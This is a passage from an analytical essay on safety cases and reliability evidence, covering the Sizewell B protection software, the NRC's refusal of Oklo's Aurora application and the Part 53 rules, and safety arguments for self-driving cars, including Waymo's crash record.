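The formula also assumes, among other things, that the tests are realistic, with each type of fault appearing about as often as it would in service. Otherwise they can miss failures. The European rocket Ariane 5, for example, reused guidance software from Ariane 4, and the software failed on the first launch in 1996 because the new rocket accelerated harder than the old one. Tests under Ariane 4 conditions would have missed this, however many were run.

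The tests must be independent too. Simulating the same pipe break 4,600 times provides little more information than simulating it once. If the program stores earlier readings, one test may affect the next unless the testers reset the program or simulate a realistic history. The testers must also judge every result correctly, which can be difficult when the right response depends on dozens of signals changing over several seconds.

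Finally, the program must stay the same. Engineers who correct a fault may introduce another, so the cautious course is to treat the corrected program as new and start counting again.

Experience in service is a poor substitute for these tests, because a protection system rarely has to act. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025) reports that the operator hopes to keep Sizewell B running until 2055, 60 years after it opened. If the reactor needed protection twice a year throughout that time and the software worked on all 120 occasions, this would show, at 99% confidence, only that the software fails on less than about 4% of demands.

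### From one in 10,000 to one in 1,000

In 1991 the Inspectorate judged that a software-based safety system could reach a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand, provided the owner fully met the special case procedure. It considered one in 100,000 impossible to demonstrate with the methods available. The final safety case for Sizewell B relied on a less demanding figure of one in 1,000.

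The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software met this figure. They based their judgement on Westinghouse's development process, the analysis of the code and the results of dynamic tests. Other specialists thought the owner should also have tested the system with a statistically representative set of demands, which would have allowed a direct calculation like the one above. They wanted more confidence that the software met the same figure.

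Littlewood and colleagues could find no objective basis for deciding whether this extra confidence was necessary. The 4,600 tests given by the formula would have taken about 16 days, so running time was not a serious obstacle. Working out a realistic mix of faults and checking every result would have been much harder. Experts who had studied the system for years still disagreed about which kinds of evidence were essential, which supports the critics' complaint that regulators have no agreed standard for judging an unusual safety argument.

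### The system without software

The owner could accept a modest reliability figure for the software because Sizewell B had a second protection system, which used hard-wired circuits instead of computers. The primary system covered every fault in the design basis, the list of faults the designers had to guard against, while the secondary system covered only the more likely ones. The safety case assumed that the secondary system would fail once in 10,000 demands, a tenth of the failure rate assumed for the computers.

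Invented figures can illustrate this. Suppose one type of fault happens once a year. With the computers alone, the reactor would go unprotected about once in 1,000 years. Adding a backup that fails independently of them reduces this to once in 10 million years. Suppose a second type of fault, which the backup does not cover, happens once in 10,000 years. The computers alone would leave the reactor unprotected from it once in 10 million years, the same rate as for the common fault with the backup.

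The first of these calculations makes the strong assumption that the two systems fail independently. Both might rely on the same mistaken estimate of how quickly pressure rises after a pipe breaks, for example. Littlewood and colleagues therefore thought that trust in a hard-wired backup should rest on the backup being simple enough to rule out some kinds of design error, rather than on multiplying the two probabilities. They were more sceptical about using one program to back up another, and as a rule of thumb expected the second program to improve reliability by little more than a factor of ten.

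In an open letter to the Inspectorate, reported by The Independent, specialists from the British Computer Society argued that the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable and suggested upgrading the hard-wired backup system. According to Hansard (1993), the Inspectorate and Nuclear Electric had both replied by March 1993. The Inspectorate said that it was already considering every safety issue in the letter, and Nuclear Electric saw no need to change the computer system.

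The Society was right about the software, but the safety case did not need the software to be completely reliable. The Society's point about the backup was stronger. For the rarer faults, the plant relied on the computers with no equivalent second system, so the safety case also depended on engineers having correctly judged that those faults were rare.

### The study group's verdict

The government's advisory committee on nuclear safety set up Littlewood's study group in March 1995. Its members knew the subject well, but not all of them were outsiders, since one worked for Nuclear Electric. Hunns and Wainwright, who wrote the regulator's account of Sizewell B, also took part, Hunns as the regulator's observer and Wainwright as technical secretary. In its report, the group still criticised how the industry and its regulators dealt with software.

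The group saw novelty as a risk, and one that software makes easier to take. Replacing relays with a computer lets designers add functions that were previously impractical, and each one is another opportunity for a mistake. The group recommended keeping the most critical functions separate from everything else and being suspicious of new features that do not improve safety. It also warned against using neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data, in systems where safety depends on very high reliability, because their behaviour could be unpredictable and users could not readily check their recommendations.

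The group concluded that a safety case should not require software to be more reliable than engineers can demonstrate. If a plant needs a failure probability of one in a million, its designers should find other ways to reduce the risk instead of claiming that figure for a program. The group also wanted every safety case for software to include a measurement of reliability, from either failure-free testing or service in similar conditions.

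It reviewed some 24 existing standards and concluded that meeting them could not by itself show that a system was fit for use. The standards gave too little guidance on how to demonstrate compliance and on what evidence and reasoning a safety case needed. Software also changed faster than international committees could revise their documents. This is good evidence for goal-based regulation, since a regulator who had required only compliance with IEC 880 would have left important questions unanswered.

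The group did not think safety cases had solved the problem. It found evidence that a case acceptable in one British industry might be unacceptable in another, and it knew of no rigorous way to combine different kinds of evidence. Sizewell B had also been very expensive for the modest reliability the regulator accepted. The group wanted regulators in different countries to agree on what an acceptable demonstration should contain, so that suppliers would know before they began. It also recommended recording the project's lessons while the people involved still remembered them.

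### How the argument became a principle

The Inspectorate had included the special case procedure in the 1992 edition of its safety assessment principles. By the 2006 edition, this approach had become principle ESS.27, which covers safety systems whose reliability depends significantly on software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for inspectors, cites the papers by Hunns and Wainwright as precedents and gives MALPAS and the dynamic tests at Sizewell B as examples of independent checking.

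ESS.27 turns the three demands of the early 1990s into a two-part test, which ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the current guide, explains in detail:

- **Production excellence** covers the supplier's work. The supplier has to follow accepted software standards, run a proper quality management system and test every function, with people outside the design team checking the result.
- **Independent confidence-building** covers the finished product. A team independent of the supplier analyses the program, checks how the supplier designed and built it, and assesses the tests, preferably using different methods from the supplier's.

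A strong result in one part may reduce what the developer has to do in the other, but both have to be sound. If the supplier's process has a weakness, the developer must compensate with extra work aimed at it, such as further analysis of a module that the supplier did not review properly. The developer cannot also count that work as an independent check.

The guide also explains what to do when the independent team finds many faults, which suggest that the supplier's process has let through others like them. The developer has to correct the faults, re-examine that process, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. The independent team's results therefore also test the claim of production excellence.

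Under the 2008 guide, assessors outside the owner's purchasing group should have their own budget, be free to reach their own conclusions and be able to report to the company's main board. At Sizewell B, Nuclear Electric had a conflict of interest because it needed approval for the station and also organised much of the assessment. The guide's conditions reduce this kind of conflict, and the regulator also makes its own judgement.

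ONR has kept the limit of one in 10,000 for any single computer-based safety system, although it would consider a case for a better figure if software engineering improves. Where the most important safety functions need different kinds of protection and one is computer-based, another should work without computers. Both requirements closely follow the reasoning at Sizewell B.

The position on statistical testing has moved towards that of the specialists who wanted more of it at Sizewell B. ESS.27 now highly recommends such testing to demonstrate numerical reliability, and the guide says that about 46,000 failure-free tests are needed to demonstrate a probability of failure of one in 10,000. Researchers at the University of Bristol developed methods for this testing that EDF Energy uses in its British nuclear plants, according to the university's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence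 in software for safe nuclear energy*. ONR still wants the case for software to rest mainly on how developers built and analysed it, with statistics in support.

Standards now have a larger role than they did at Sizewell B. Developers can use several, including IEC 60880, the successor to IEC 880, to support a claim of production excellence. They don't have to follow IEC 60880, but they must justify any departure from it. This partly answers the Canadian critics who feared that developers would keep inventing new kinds of argument. British nuclear inspectors can now compare systems under the same two headings and against the same numerical limits, though they must still judge how much checking is enough.

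The methods have also carried over to a new station, Hinkley Point C. The safety report for its reactor design (EDF Energy, 2012) includes a section on production excellence, independent confidence-building and statistical testing. The engineering company Atkins is to check the station's protection software with MALPAS. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* describes this as the tool's biggest formal proof yet.

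## New reactor designs and the refusal of Oklo's application

At Sizewell B the software was new, but the reactor was of a well-known type. Several American companies now want to build unfamiliar reactors, with much smaller cores and coolants other than water. One of them, the Californian start-up Oklo, applied in 2020 to build a small reactor called Aurora, and used its own methods to decide which accidents and equipment mattered. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused the application in January 2022 because it lacked necessary information, but did not find that the design was unsafe.

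An applicant to the NRC submits a safety analysis, and the NRC's staff review it against regulations, using guidance documents that describe some acceptable means of compliance. The legal test is whether there is reasonable assurance of "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC has long declined to define as a particular level of risk. Unlike in Britain's safety case regime, the applicant does not have to argue that the risks are ALARP. But when the regulations don't fit a design, or an applicant prefers its own method, American reviewers, like British inspectors, must decide whether an unfamiliar argument is good enough.

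### Rules written for water-cooled reactors

The main American licensing rules, known as Part 50, date from 1956. The NRC (2026) acknowledges that they were written with light-water reactors in mind, which use ordinary water as the coolant. In a reactor like Sizewell B's, this water is at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a pipe breaks, the water turns to steam, the fuel may overheat and the broken pipe can lash about and damage other equipment. One of the general design criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires designers to protect important equipment against loss-of-coolant accidents, whipping pipes and discharging fluids.

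A reactor cooled by liquid sodium works at close to atmospheric pressure, so a pipe break is much less violent. But sodium burns in air, a hazard that rules for high-pressure water did not need to cover. The developer of a sodium-cooled reactor had to ask for exemptions from the rules that did not fit and persuade the NRC that it had dealt with hazards the rules left out. Part 50 also prescribes how many operators a plant must have, which may be far too many for a tiny reactor that needs little attention.

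Most of the old rules still made sense for new designs. Any reactor has to withstand earthquakes, control its radioactive waste and keep its workers' radiation doses down. The problem was that each applicant had to go through the rules and argue about which ones applied.

### Oklo's own methods

Aurora was very different from existing power stations. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*, the reactor would have produced about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, roughly a thousandth of the output of a large nuclear plant. It would have used heat pipes instead of pumped water to remove heat from the core. Heat pipes are sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. Oklo hoped the reactor could run for up to 20 years without refuelling.

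Oklo applied in March 2020 for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation and requires a complete design. The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) gives a detailed history of the review. NRC staff found large gaps in the application from the start. Normally they would have listed the gaps and given the applicant up to six months to fill them before accepting the application, but they accepted it in June 2020 and devised a special two-step review. The first step, which they expected to take five months, would settle four basic issues, and the second would be the full technical review. They still hoped to finish both steps within the NRC's usual 36 months.

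Two of the four issues were never settled. One was Oklo's method for choosing the accident that the plant had to withstand. Oklo proposed to consider the possible accidents, set aside those that were not credible, and analyse the worst of the rest, which it called the maximum credible accident. The result depends on which accidents the engineers set aside. Suppose that when one heat pipe fails, its neighbours get hotter. If the engineers decide that a whole row of pipes could not credibly fail together, they may analyse only the failure of a single pipe. Even if all their later calculations are correct, they could miss a more serious accident.

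The other issue was how to classify equipment. Equipment that a plant relies on in a serious accident counts as safety-related and must meet strict quality requirements. Oklo claimed that Aurora needed no safety-related equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or retain radioactive material. This could be true of a small enough reactor, because its heat might escape through the walls without cooling equipment. But it is a bold claim, and accepting it would have exempted the plant from many of the usual checks. The staff said that Oklo had not given enough technical detail to explain how it reached this conclusion.

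### Why the staff stopped the review

The staff held public meetings with Oklo in August 2020, sent written questions in September and examined the company's internal documents in October. Oklo replied on 30 October. In November the staff wrote that the replies had helped them understand the approach but were not enough to plan the full review. In December Oklo asked them to pause, and it then decided to explain its two methods in general reports that it could also use for later reactors.

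Oklo submitted the reports in July 2021. In August the staff listed five areas where the accident report needed more information and three where the classification report did. The staff held three more meetings in September, and Oklo sent revised versions in October. The staff found no substantive new information in them. They concluded that the original reports had contained "conceptual information, rather than repeatable methodologies", and that the revisions had not fixed this.

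A method is repeatable if two competent teams who apply it to the same design get much the same answer. "Set aside accidents that are not credible" is only a concept. To make it a method, Oklo would have had to specify how to compile the list of accidents, what makes an accident credible, and how to treat borderline cases. Oklo proposed to fill one gap by requiring users of its accident method to have an approved quality assurance programme. The staff replied that this was not specific enough, because users would still not know how to carry out the method.

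On 6 January 2022 the NRC denied the application "without prejudice", which meant Oklo could apply again. The staff wrote that they had made no findings about the safety of the design.

Oklo gave a different account. Wesoff's *Nuclear startup Oklo gets thumbs-down from regulators* reports that the company called the decision incredibly surprising and said it had responded to every request for information, and that the last thing it had heard from the NRC was that its information was helpful. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the staff's complaint was about the content of Oklo's replies, and the NRC's list of correspondence, *Combined License Application Documents for Aurora*, shows that Oklo did reply to each of the written questions of September 2020. It is harder to understand why Oklo would have thought in late 2021 that the staff were satisfied, since the staff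 had rejected the first versions of both reports in August and warned in September that some of the planned changes looked inadequate.

The refusal of Oklo's application gives some support to both sides of the debate about goal-based regulation. Rigid rules did not stop Aurora, since the NRC changed its own procedures to consider new methods. The Canadian critics of safety cases would point out that the reviewers and Oklo spent 22 months on how to conduct the safety argument and never reached whether the reactor was safe.

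### An agreed way to build the argument

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, had already published an alternative method called the Licensing Modernization Project. The NRC endorsed it in June 2020 as one acceptable approach for reactors that do not use light water. The method covers the two issues that led to the refusal of Oklo's application, along with defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that no single failure is disastrous. Oklo had taken part in a trial of an early version. It applied three months before the endorsement, but it still chose not to use the method in its 2021 reports.

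Engineers using the method start with a risk assessment, tracing how failures could combine and estimating how often each combination would happen. They then sort these events by frequency. The table gives the method's categories, with an invented example for a reactor with ordinary pumps, a backup cooling system and a third system that relies on natural airflow.

| Category | Frequency for one plant | Invented example |
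|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | Once in 100 years or more often | The pumps lose power (once in 20 years) |
| Design-basis event | Between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years | The backup fails too (once in 2,000 years) |
| Beyond-design-basis event | Between once in 10,000 and once in 2 million years | Air cooling fails as well (once in 200,000 years) |

Next, the engineers estimate the radiation dose that each event would cause at the edge of the site and compare it with a target, which is stricter for common events than for rare ones. From this they learn which equipment the plant depends on. In the example, they might decide that the design-basis event stays within its target because of the air cooling, and so classify the cooling as safety-related.

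They then analyse the event again, assuming that only safety-related equipment works. The pumps and the backup no longer count, even if they would probably help, so air cooling alone has to keep the dose below a legal limit. Finally, the engineers look for places where the plant relies too heavily on one layer of protection or on uncertain figures.

This is close to the templates that Wassyng and colleagues recommend. The method does not specify a coolant or a number of pumps, so two very different reactors could both pass. But reviewers know in advance what steps to expect and can ask why an event is in one category rather than another. Oklo's reviewers had no such categories.

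The method's weak point is its frequency estimates. Romney Duffey, who commented on later NRC rules that use similar categories, objected that nobody can verify very low frequencies from experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, mostly with water as the coolant. That is barely enough to draw any conclusion about an event that happens once in 10,000 years, and a new design has no operating record. Engineers have to estimate its frequencies from the failure rates of parts, some of which are also new. The method can organise the argument without supplying the missing evidence, which is why it also requires defence in depth.

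### Designs that got further

In the autumn of 2021, Kairos Power applied for a permit to build Hermes, a 35-megawatt test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten fluoride salt. The NRC granted the construction permit in December 2023. Kairos did not use the Licensing Modernization Project for Hermes either. Like Oklo, it based much of its argument on a single severe accident.

Kairos differed in how it chose the accident. It used a maximum *hypothetical* accident, an approach that NRC guidance for research and test reactors already described. The engineers assume conditions worse than any they expect, without having to explain how those conditions could arise, and calculate how much radioactive material would escape. They must show that the assumed release is larger than any realistic accident would cause, but they do not need to prove that worse accidents are incredible. Kairos had also obtained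 NRC approval for its main design criteria and coolant specification before it applied.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Oklo, because a construction permit requires only a preliminary design and Kairos still needed a separate licence to operate Hermes. Hermes also produces no electricity and is meant to provide experience for later plants. But Oklo could have made the same choices. A developer with a new technology can apply for a more limited permission first and use what it learns to support a later application for a broader one.

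TerraPower used the Licensing Modernization Project for Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. It applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and the NRC's staff completed their safety evaluation in December 2025. The staff did not have to settle the basic method before they could begin, although Wesoff had thought Oklo's refusal was a bad sign for TerraPower.

Britain has a standard procedure, Generic Design Assessment, for reviewing new reactor designs in stages. A developer can ask the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators to assess a design before anyone has chosen a site. The regulators first agree the scope and timetable with the developer, then look for fundamental problems, and then examine the safety case in detail. A successful developer receives confirmation that the design is acceptable, but whoever builds the plant still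 needs a site licence. Rolls-Royce SMR's 470-megawatt reactor entered the assessment in April 2022 and reached the third and last step in July 2024.

The NRC's two-step review of Aurora had a similar purpose, but the staff improvised it after Oklo had applied for a full licence. Under the British procedure, Oklo would probably have learned earlier, with less at stake, that its methods were incomplete, but it would still have had to complete them. The Rolls-Royce reactor is also a much easier test, because it is cooled by pressurised water and much of the experience from plants like Sizewell B applies to it.

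### The goals in Part 53

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would work for any type of reactor. The result was Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) presents it as an alternative to the older rules, which developers can still use. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear companies, describes the Licensing Modernization Project as central to the new rule in its overview, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

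The Code of Federal Regulations (2026) sets out two main safety goals in Part 53. The first concerns design-basis accidents, the serious accidents that a plant's safety-related equipment must be able to handle. A person at the edge of the controlled area around the plant must not receive more than 25 rem in any two hours after the release begins. The same limit applies to a person at the outer boundary of the surrounding low-population zone over the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. A footnote explains that 25 rem is a reference value for testing designs, not an acceptable dose for the public.

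The second goal covers all the other events that the designers have to consider, including rarer and more severe ones. The applicant has to measure the overall risk and show that it meets objectives "acceptable to" the NRC. The rule gives no number, but it requires defence in depth to compensate for uncertainty. For these events, the applicant may not rely on a single design feature, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust".

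Part 53 drops the general design criteria, including the one about whipping pipes. Applicants must work out for themselves what could go wrong with their design. They submit a staffing plan instead of following a fixed table of operator numbers, and they can use a wider range of engineering codes to inspect and test equipment. They should no longer need exemptions from rules meant for water-cooled plants.

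The new rule still prescribes a good deal. The eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* (2026), part of the government's online edition of the code, include the following:

- Safety-related equipment must follow codes and standards that the NRC accepts, wherever these apply, and must meet its quality assurance rules.
- Designers must use fire-resistant materials wherever practical, and a burst or accidental discharge of a fire suppression system must not disable safety equipment.
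- The plant must always be able to stop the nuclear reaction and cool the fuel for a long time afterwards.
- The operator must update the risk assessment at least every five years.

The applicant must also demonstrate that each design feature does its job, through analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these. This requirement bears directly on Oklo's problem. An applicant may still argue that its reactor needs very little safety equipment, but must support the claim with evidence about the features that replace that equipment.

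### Objections from both sides

The NRC (2026) answered 152 submissions on the draft of Part 53, some from people who thought the rule was still too prescriptive. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the requirement that applicants provide "design features and programmatic controls", arguing that a true goal would name only the result. The NRC kept the wording, which it said did not impose any particular technical solution. Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor developer, called the rule more complex and burdensome than Part 50. It also complained that the 25 rem limit had no frequency attached, so applicants could not tell how unlikely a larger dose had to be.

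This last complaint is about a real drawback of setting goals. Under Part 53, applicants propose their own criteria for many events and find out during the review whether the NRC accepts them. Guidance can reduce the uncertainty, but applicants may then treat the guidance as the real rule.

Others thought the NRC was conceding too much. One commenter wanted a limit of 5 rem instead of 25, and another pointed to international recommendations of 2 to 10 rem for the public in an emergency. The NRC replied that it judges a design on many criteria together, so safety does not depend on this value alone. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, had attacked an earlier draft. Common Dreams (2022) reported his fear that it would allow untried reactors in densely populated areas without evacuation plans or highly trained operators. Under the final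 rule, the NRC prefers sites with few people nearby, but an applicant may try to justify a more populated one.

Tom Gurdziel, who sent the NRC more than two dozen comments, raised the problem of evidence most directly. He argued that Part 53 was the wrong approach for reactors with no operating experience. He proposed that a small panel of experts in each type of reactor judge the first ones, and that the general rule apply only after five to seven years of operation. The NRC agreed that first-of-a-kind applications would be hard to prepare and review, but thought it could largely deal with the problem through early discussions with developers, its reviews, and inspections during construction and operation.

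Early discussions did not help much with Aurora. Before applying, Oklo met the staff to discuss its core design, risk analysis and other subjects. By the staff's account, Oklo then left their feedback out of the application and changed parts of the design. Such discussions can reveal a gap in the evidence, but the applicant has to be willing and able to fill it. Gurdziel's panel would have had the same difficulty, though its members might have known more about heat pipes.

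### Less time to judge

Part 53 was nearly finished in May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. The order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and set an 18-month limit for reviewing new reactors. NEI Magazine reports that NRC officials expect Part 53 to keep reviews within this limit and perhaps halve the cost of an application.

Natrium shows what the limit can mean in practice. The NRC had planned to finish that review in August 2026, but the staff completed their evaluation about nine months early. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* attributes this to political pressure and says that the staff cut their review short. The early finish does not prove that the review was poor, since TerraPower had used an agreed method that was meant partly to speed up reviews. But the deadline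 also applies to applicants who bring a new method of their own. The staff spent 22 months on Aurora without completing the first step, though Oklo's request for a pause was in force for about half of that time. With only 18 months for the whole review, they would have to refuse such an application sooner or accept less thorough answers.

The executive order has also led the NRC back towards fixed numbers. A 2026 NRC proposal to amend Part 50 would define two classes of accident and use "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to sort events between them. The NRC would set the thresholds in guidance. This would give developers more certainty and partly answer the complaint about missing frequencies, but for a new design, the data behind a threshold would mostly come from other kinds of reactor.

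### Evidence from test reactors

Developers of unusual reactors have some experience to draw on. Aurora's fuel is metal, like that of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, which ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994. In 1986 its operators disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main coolant pumps at full power. The reactor's power fell without intervention because the core expanded as it heated up, which slowed the nuclear reaction. A test like this is strong evidence for a design that closely resembles the old reactor. The 2020 version of Aurora used heat pipes, so the old reactor's record of cooling with pumped sodium was less relevant to it.

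Oklo has since redesigned Aurora as a much larger, sodium-cooled plant and found another route to a first reactor. The NRC licenses commercial reactors, but the US Department of Energy can authorise reactors for research and demonstration. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects for a pilot programme to get new designs running quickly. In June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026), the department approved the preliminary safety analysis for the first Aurora plant, at Idaho National Laboratory. The analysis covers hazards, accidents and safety controls, much the same subjects on which the NRC had found Oklo's application incomplete in 2022. The approval does not overturn the NRC's decision, because the design is different and the department applies its own standards. Oklo is also seeking an NRC licence for commercial operation.

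Those standards are in dispute. In January 2026 a National Public Radio reporter revealed that the department had rewritten its safety and security directives for the pilot reactors without announcing it. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, objected that the department had replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with vague standards that left much to the companies. On this description, the department has moved sharply towards goal-based regulation. Wilkinson's defence of the offshore regime depended on a regulator that challenged the operator hard. The department is awkwardly placed to do that, because it also selected the projects and wants them to succeed quickly. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s partly to separate regulating nuclear power from promoting it.

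The pilot programme has started to produce operating experience. *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026) reported in August that Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas, a test reactor for making isotopes, was the fifth in the programme to start a sustained nuclear reaction. *US test reactor cleared for operations* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the department cleared the reactor for unrestricted operation in November, and that a new NRC rule allows developers to use data from such projects in applications for commercial licences.

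Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two anti-nuclear groups, had opposed the draft of that rule, arguing that it changed the safety standard and conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC says it will still evaluate the safety of each commercial plant independently. If it does, the test reactors could supply what Oklo lacked in 2020, but only for the parts the designs share. For example, Oklo plans to use Groves to test the reliability of the mechanisms that move control rods, and those results may well apply to Aurora. They will not show how Aurora's larger, sodium-cooled core would behave if its cooling failed.

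## Self-driving vehicles

Driving has a much longer safety record than any kind of reactor. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and police forces and insurers record many of the crashes. This gives a company that replaces the driver with software a benchmark to meet, and a large fleet gathers experience quickly. But deaths are so rare per mile that a company cannot find out before launch whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

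### Rules written for a human driver

In the United States, manufacturers certify that each car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set specific tests for features such as brakes and airbags, while the states test and license drivers. Neither system tests how well software drives a car. The federal tests do not check whether it recognises a pedestrian or gives way to a fire engine, and the state driving tests are for human drivers.

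Most vehicle rules still make sense for driverless cars, which need good brakes as much as any other car, but a few are obsolete. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, proposed in June 2026 to stop requiring brake pedals in driverless vehicles. The requirements for braking performance would stay.

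The industry's engineering standards had a similar gap, described in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller. Engineers rate each hazard partly by how easily the driver could keep control, a criterion that is hard to apply when nobody is driving. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor's range is too short.

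Engineers have also usually relied on a person to keep a system within the operating environment its safety case covers. For example, a pilot is supposed to avoid weather the aircraft was not built for. But a driverless car has to detect thick fog for itself and then do something safe.

### What UL 4600 asks for

In 2020, the American standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the work on it. The standard requires a developer to write a safety case that covers the whole vehicle and the external systems that support it. It does not specify which sensors to fit, which tests to run or how low the risk must be.

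The standard's main tool is a long list of prompts, which *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) compares to the question "Have you considered this?" If a prompt concerns road users who behave unexpectedly, one developer might answer with tests of how its car responds to people who step out between parked vehicles. Another might limit its trucks to motorways and argue that pedestrians are rare there. Either answer could satisfy the standard, but a developer who left the subject out would have to explain why.

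This offers some protection against blind spots, much as the Canadian critics hoped templates would. UL 4600 is looser than their templates, though, because it lacks fixed criteria for accepting evidence. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk, as defined by the safety case. Koopman and Widen point out that this leaves the developer to decide what "safe" means.

Developers can choose from several safety thresholds. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists ALARP (reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable") and a rule that a new system must generally be at least as good as the existing one. The most popular is "positive risk balance", which means that automated vehicles do less harm than human drivers.

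UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep checking the argument after launch. They attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in the safety case. Some, such as how often the software fails to detect an object, give early warning, while others count harm, such as crashes. If an indicator shows that a claim was false, the developer has to find out why, and may have to take the fleet off the road in the meantime.

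### How many miles it takes

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. They used the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The reasoning is the same as for the tests at Sizewell B, with miles in place of simulated faults. If a fleet is only as safe as the average driver, its chance of covering *m* miles without a death is about:

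e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × *m*)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, this chance must fall to 5%:

*m* = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If anyone dies along the way, the fleet has to go further:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
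|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The answer also depends on the year chosen for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the death rate rose from 1.11 per 100 million miles in 2019 to 1.37 during the pandemic, and attributes the rise to more dangerous driving. Against the higher rate, a fleet would need only about 219 million miles without a death, so the cars would look better because human driving had worsened.

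No developer could collect this evidence with a small test fleet before launch. Koopman and Wagner therefore proposed in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) to base the launch decision on testing, careful engineering, a good safety culture and a commitment to learn from what happens on the road. Wagner and Carlan, whose framework follows this approach, acknowledge that confidence in the safety indicators is low at launch because there is too little data. The first driverless miles are therefore partly an experiment involving other road users who were not asked to take part.

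Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner than deaths do. American police record about 2.1 crashes per million miles, nearly 200 times the number of deaths. A fleet can show a difference in crashes within a few million miles, but how much this reveals about deaths is an open question.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, in five metropolitan areas. It compared their crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

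| Type of crash | Reduction reported by Waymo |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

Researchers outside Waymo have found a smaller but still large benefit. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. The study found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. This figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's own, because many of these crashes injure nobody.

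Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general. Because Waymo's cars are modern, the researchers also compared them with recent models that have driver-assistance features, and still found 90% fewer claims.

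Jang examined the types of crashes involving driverless cars, using reports that operators must file with NHTSA. A smaller share of these crashes than of human drivers' crashes involved one vehicle turning across another's path or a single vehicle hitting something. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into the driverless car about eight times as often as it ran into the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

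Jang also found that injury figures need careful reading, because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no occupants to hurt. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving automated vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only automated vehicles with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Empty cars do spare people from injury, but that reduction isn't evidence of how well the software drives.

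The operators write the crash reports themselves, which is another weakness. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle. Jang used a language model to read the written accounts of these crashes, and its output agreed in only seven.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over 270 million miles, which is too few for a firm comparison. People also died in crashes involving Waymo vehicles during those miles. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the motorcyclist.

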